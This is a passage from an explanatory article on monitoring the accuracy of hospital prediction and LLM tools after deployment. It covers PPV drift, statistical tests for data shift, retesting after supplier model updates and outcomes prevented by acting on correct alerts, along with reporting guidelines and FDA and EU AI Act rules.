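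The flag rate alone can't show whether PPV has changed. A rise from 6.7% to 9% could mean more infections, which would raise PPV, or more false alarms, which would lower it. Concept shift can also lower PPV without changing the flag rate.

Monitoring only the AUROC has a similar weakness. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates, partly because the frequency of kidney injury had changed. A fixed cut-off on such a model would gradually correspond to a different actual risk.

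Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests, and they separate two questions. One is whether the data have changed at all:

H₀: p₀ = p₁

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after launch, and H₀ is the assumption that the test tries to reject. The other question is whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ:

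H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

M₀ and M₁ are the values of a measure such as PPV before and after launch. τ is the largest drop the hospital would tolerate, such as 0.10 for a drop of ten percentage points.

Staff can test for changes in the inputs without reading charts. For a single number, such as the patient's age or the length of the notes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the old and new distributions over their whole range, while the Anderson–Darling test is better at detecting changes in rare, extreme values. Whole notes are harder to test because tests on data with very many dimensions need large samples to detect changes. With enough patients, these tests will also detect differences that don't matter, such as a three-month rise in average age. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models and leave out LLMs.

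Testing for a fall in PPV or for concept shift requires labels, because both depend on which patients actually had the condition. Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem and suggest methods that choose the most informative cases to label. A practical approach for a hospital is to review extra charts when a test detects a change in the inputs. The hospital should limit the number of tests, because twenty independent tests a week at the 5% level would produce one false alarm a week on average even if nothing had changed, unless staff use a method that limits false alarms across all of them.

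### Retesting when the model or prompt changes

An LLM tool can change overnight even if its patients don't. Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, warn that an unannounced update from the supplier can make a published result out of date within weeks. They cite a study in which a widely used model's accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% in four months. Guan and colleagues cite another in which GPT-4 changed its answers to 25.5% of a set of radiology exam questions when retested several months later. That figure overstates the effect of updates, because an LLM can also give different answers to the same question on the same day. Both studies tested models that are now old, but newer and more capable models also carry this risk if suppliers update them without notice.

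Rerunning the tool on its original development set, as Stanford does when a supplier changes a model, will catch gross failures, but it will not give the new PPV if that set is enriched. The cases saved from the silent deployment are better for estimating PPV because they have the prevalence and notes seen in live use, and their correct answers are known.

A hospital can also run the old and new versions side by side on recent patients and review only the charts on which they disagree. Suppose the old version flags 670 of 10,000 patients, the new one flags 700, and both flag 600 of the same patients. Those 600 don't affect the comparison, so reviewers read just the 70 charts flagged by the old version alone and the 100 flagged by the new version alone. If they find 10 infections among the 70 and 12 among the 100, the new version finds two more infections but raises 28 more false alarms.

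### When a correct alert prevents the outcome

When a tool predicts a future event, its measured PPV can fall because clinicians act on its flags and prevent the event, even if its predictions are as good as before. Suppose the imaginary hospital adapts its tool to flag patients who are likely to develop an infection later. Of the 670 patients it flags, 180 would develop one if nobody intervened. Surgeons treat the flagged patients early and prevent 60 of those infections. Reviewers then find only 120 infections among the 670, so the measured PPV is 18% instead of 27%.

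Corbin and colleagues describe such models as appearing to be "victims of their own success". Retraining on the new data can do harm, because a model may learn that the patients whom surgeons saved were never at risk. Corbin and colleagues' own laboratory models would cause a related problem. If doctors skip tests with predictable results because of a model, those results never exist, and the model can be scored only on the cases that are hardest for it to predict.

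This distortion does not affect tools that detect a condition already present, such as diabetes or an infection documented in last week's notes. It also cannot occur during a silent deployment, which is one reason to record the PPV during one and keep it for comparison.

After launch, a hospital can correct for this distortion by withholding a random share of the flags and tracking what happens to those patients. Corbin and colleagues built this into their software. If the hospital withheld one flag in ten, 67 of the 670 patients would receive ordinary care, and about 18 of them would develop infections. The undistorted PPV would be 27%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Reducing that margin to six points would take about 2,000 flags in total. Withholding flags is ethical only while it is uncertain whether they help patients. Otherwise, reviewers can judge each flag by the signs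 that were present when the tool raised it.

### Reporting guidelines and regulation

Much of the guidance on these matters is voluntary. *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for reporting research on LLMs in health care, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, not all of which apply to every study. For evaluations that use patient records, researchers should report how many patients did and did not have the outcome. If clinical outcomes are involved, they should also compare the development and evaluation data on important clinical variables, where they can. Other items cover how they designed the prompts and with what data, how they set any thresholds, and how model updates affected performance.

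No item on the checklist specifically calls for PPV, at either the study's prevalence or the expected prevalence. A reader who has the patient counts, sensitivity and specificity can calculate both values. The checklist covers how studies are reported and excludes the reliability of deployed tools. It was meant to be revised regularly.

Researchers often leave out the details that such checklists ask for. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, found that descriptions of the data were frequently incomplete and that few studies discussed practical deployment. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis of radiology studies in which only 43.0% gave the full prompts and 21.5% gave the model version and the date of access, so a hospital could not repeat most of those tests.

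STARD-AI is a separate guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The EQUATOR Network lists *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* as published in September 2025. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021), a paper by its planners, argued that without guidance specific to AI, it was hard to judge the quality of such studies or compare their results. Neither guideline is legally binding, but a journal can make following either one a condition of publication.

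In the United States, binding rules apply only to software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law excludes administrative support software and some decision-support software that lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The rules may therefore not cover a tool that lists charts for infection reporting, but they are more likely to cover a sepsis alarm. By June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, apparently none of them based on generative AI. For many LLM tools, the hospital's own tests are probably the main check on accuracy.

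Manufacturers of regulated devices must register them, report adverse events and follow quality-management rules. Most AI devices also need FDA clearance before sale. A later change to the device can require a new submission, unless the FDA has already accepted a plan that describes the change and how the manufacturer will assess it. These general requirements don't set a minimum PPV.

The FDA's more detailed advice on test data comes from draft guidance, which it marks as nonbinding and not for implementation. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from development data and generally collect the two at different sites, and it suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for testing. Manufacturers should show that the test data represent the intended patients, including the range of disease severity, and should process the data only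 in ways that match real use. They should also describe how uncertain the reference standard is and how much clinicians disagree. A manufacturer that followed this advice would avoid many of the problems with curated development sets. The FDA has since listed the final version among the guidance it plans to publish.

Practices for monitoring tools after launch are less settled. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for such monitoring. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

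The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but its main duties for AI in medical devices do not apply yet. The Act set them to start in August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. As adopted, they cover AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and to reflect the setting where it will be used. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 72 requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to monitor how they operate. The Act does not mention PPV, so a manufacturer might satisfy Article 15 with sensitivity and specificity alone, and the hospital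 would still have to work out how many of the flags will be wrong.
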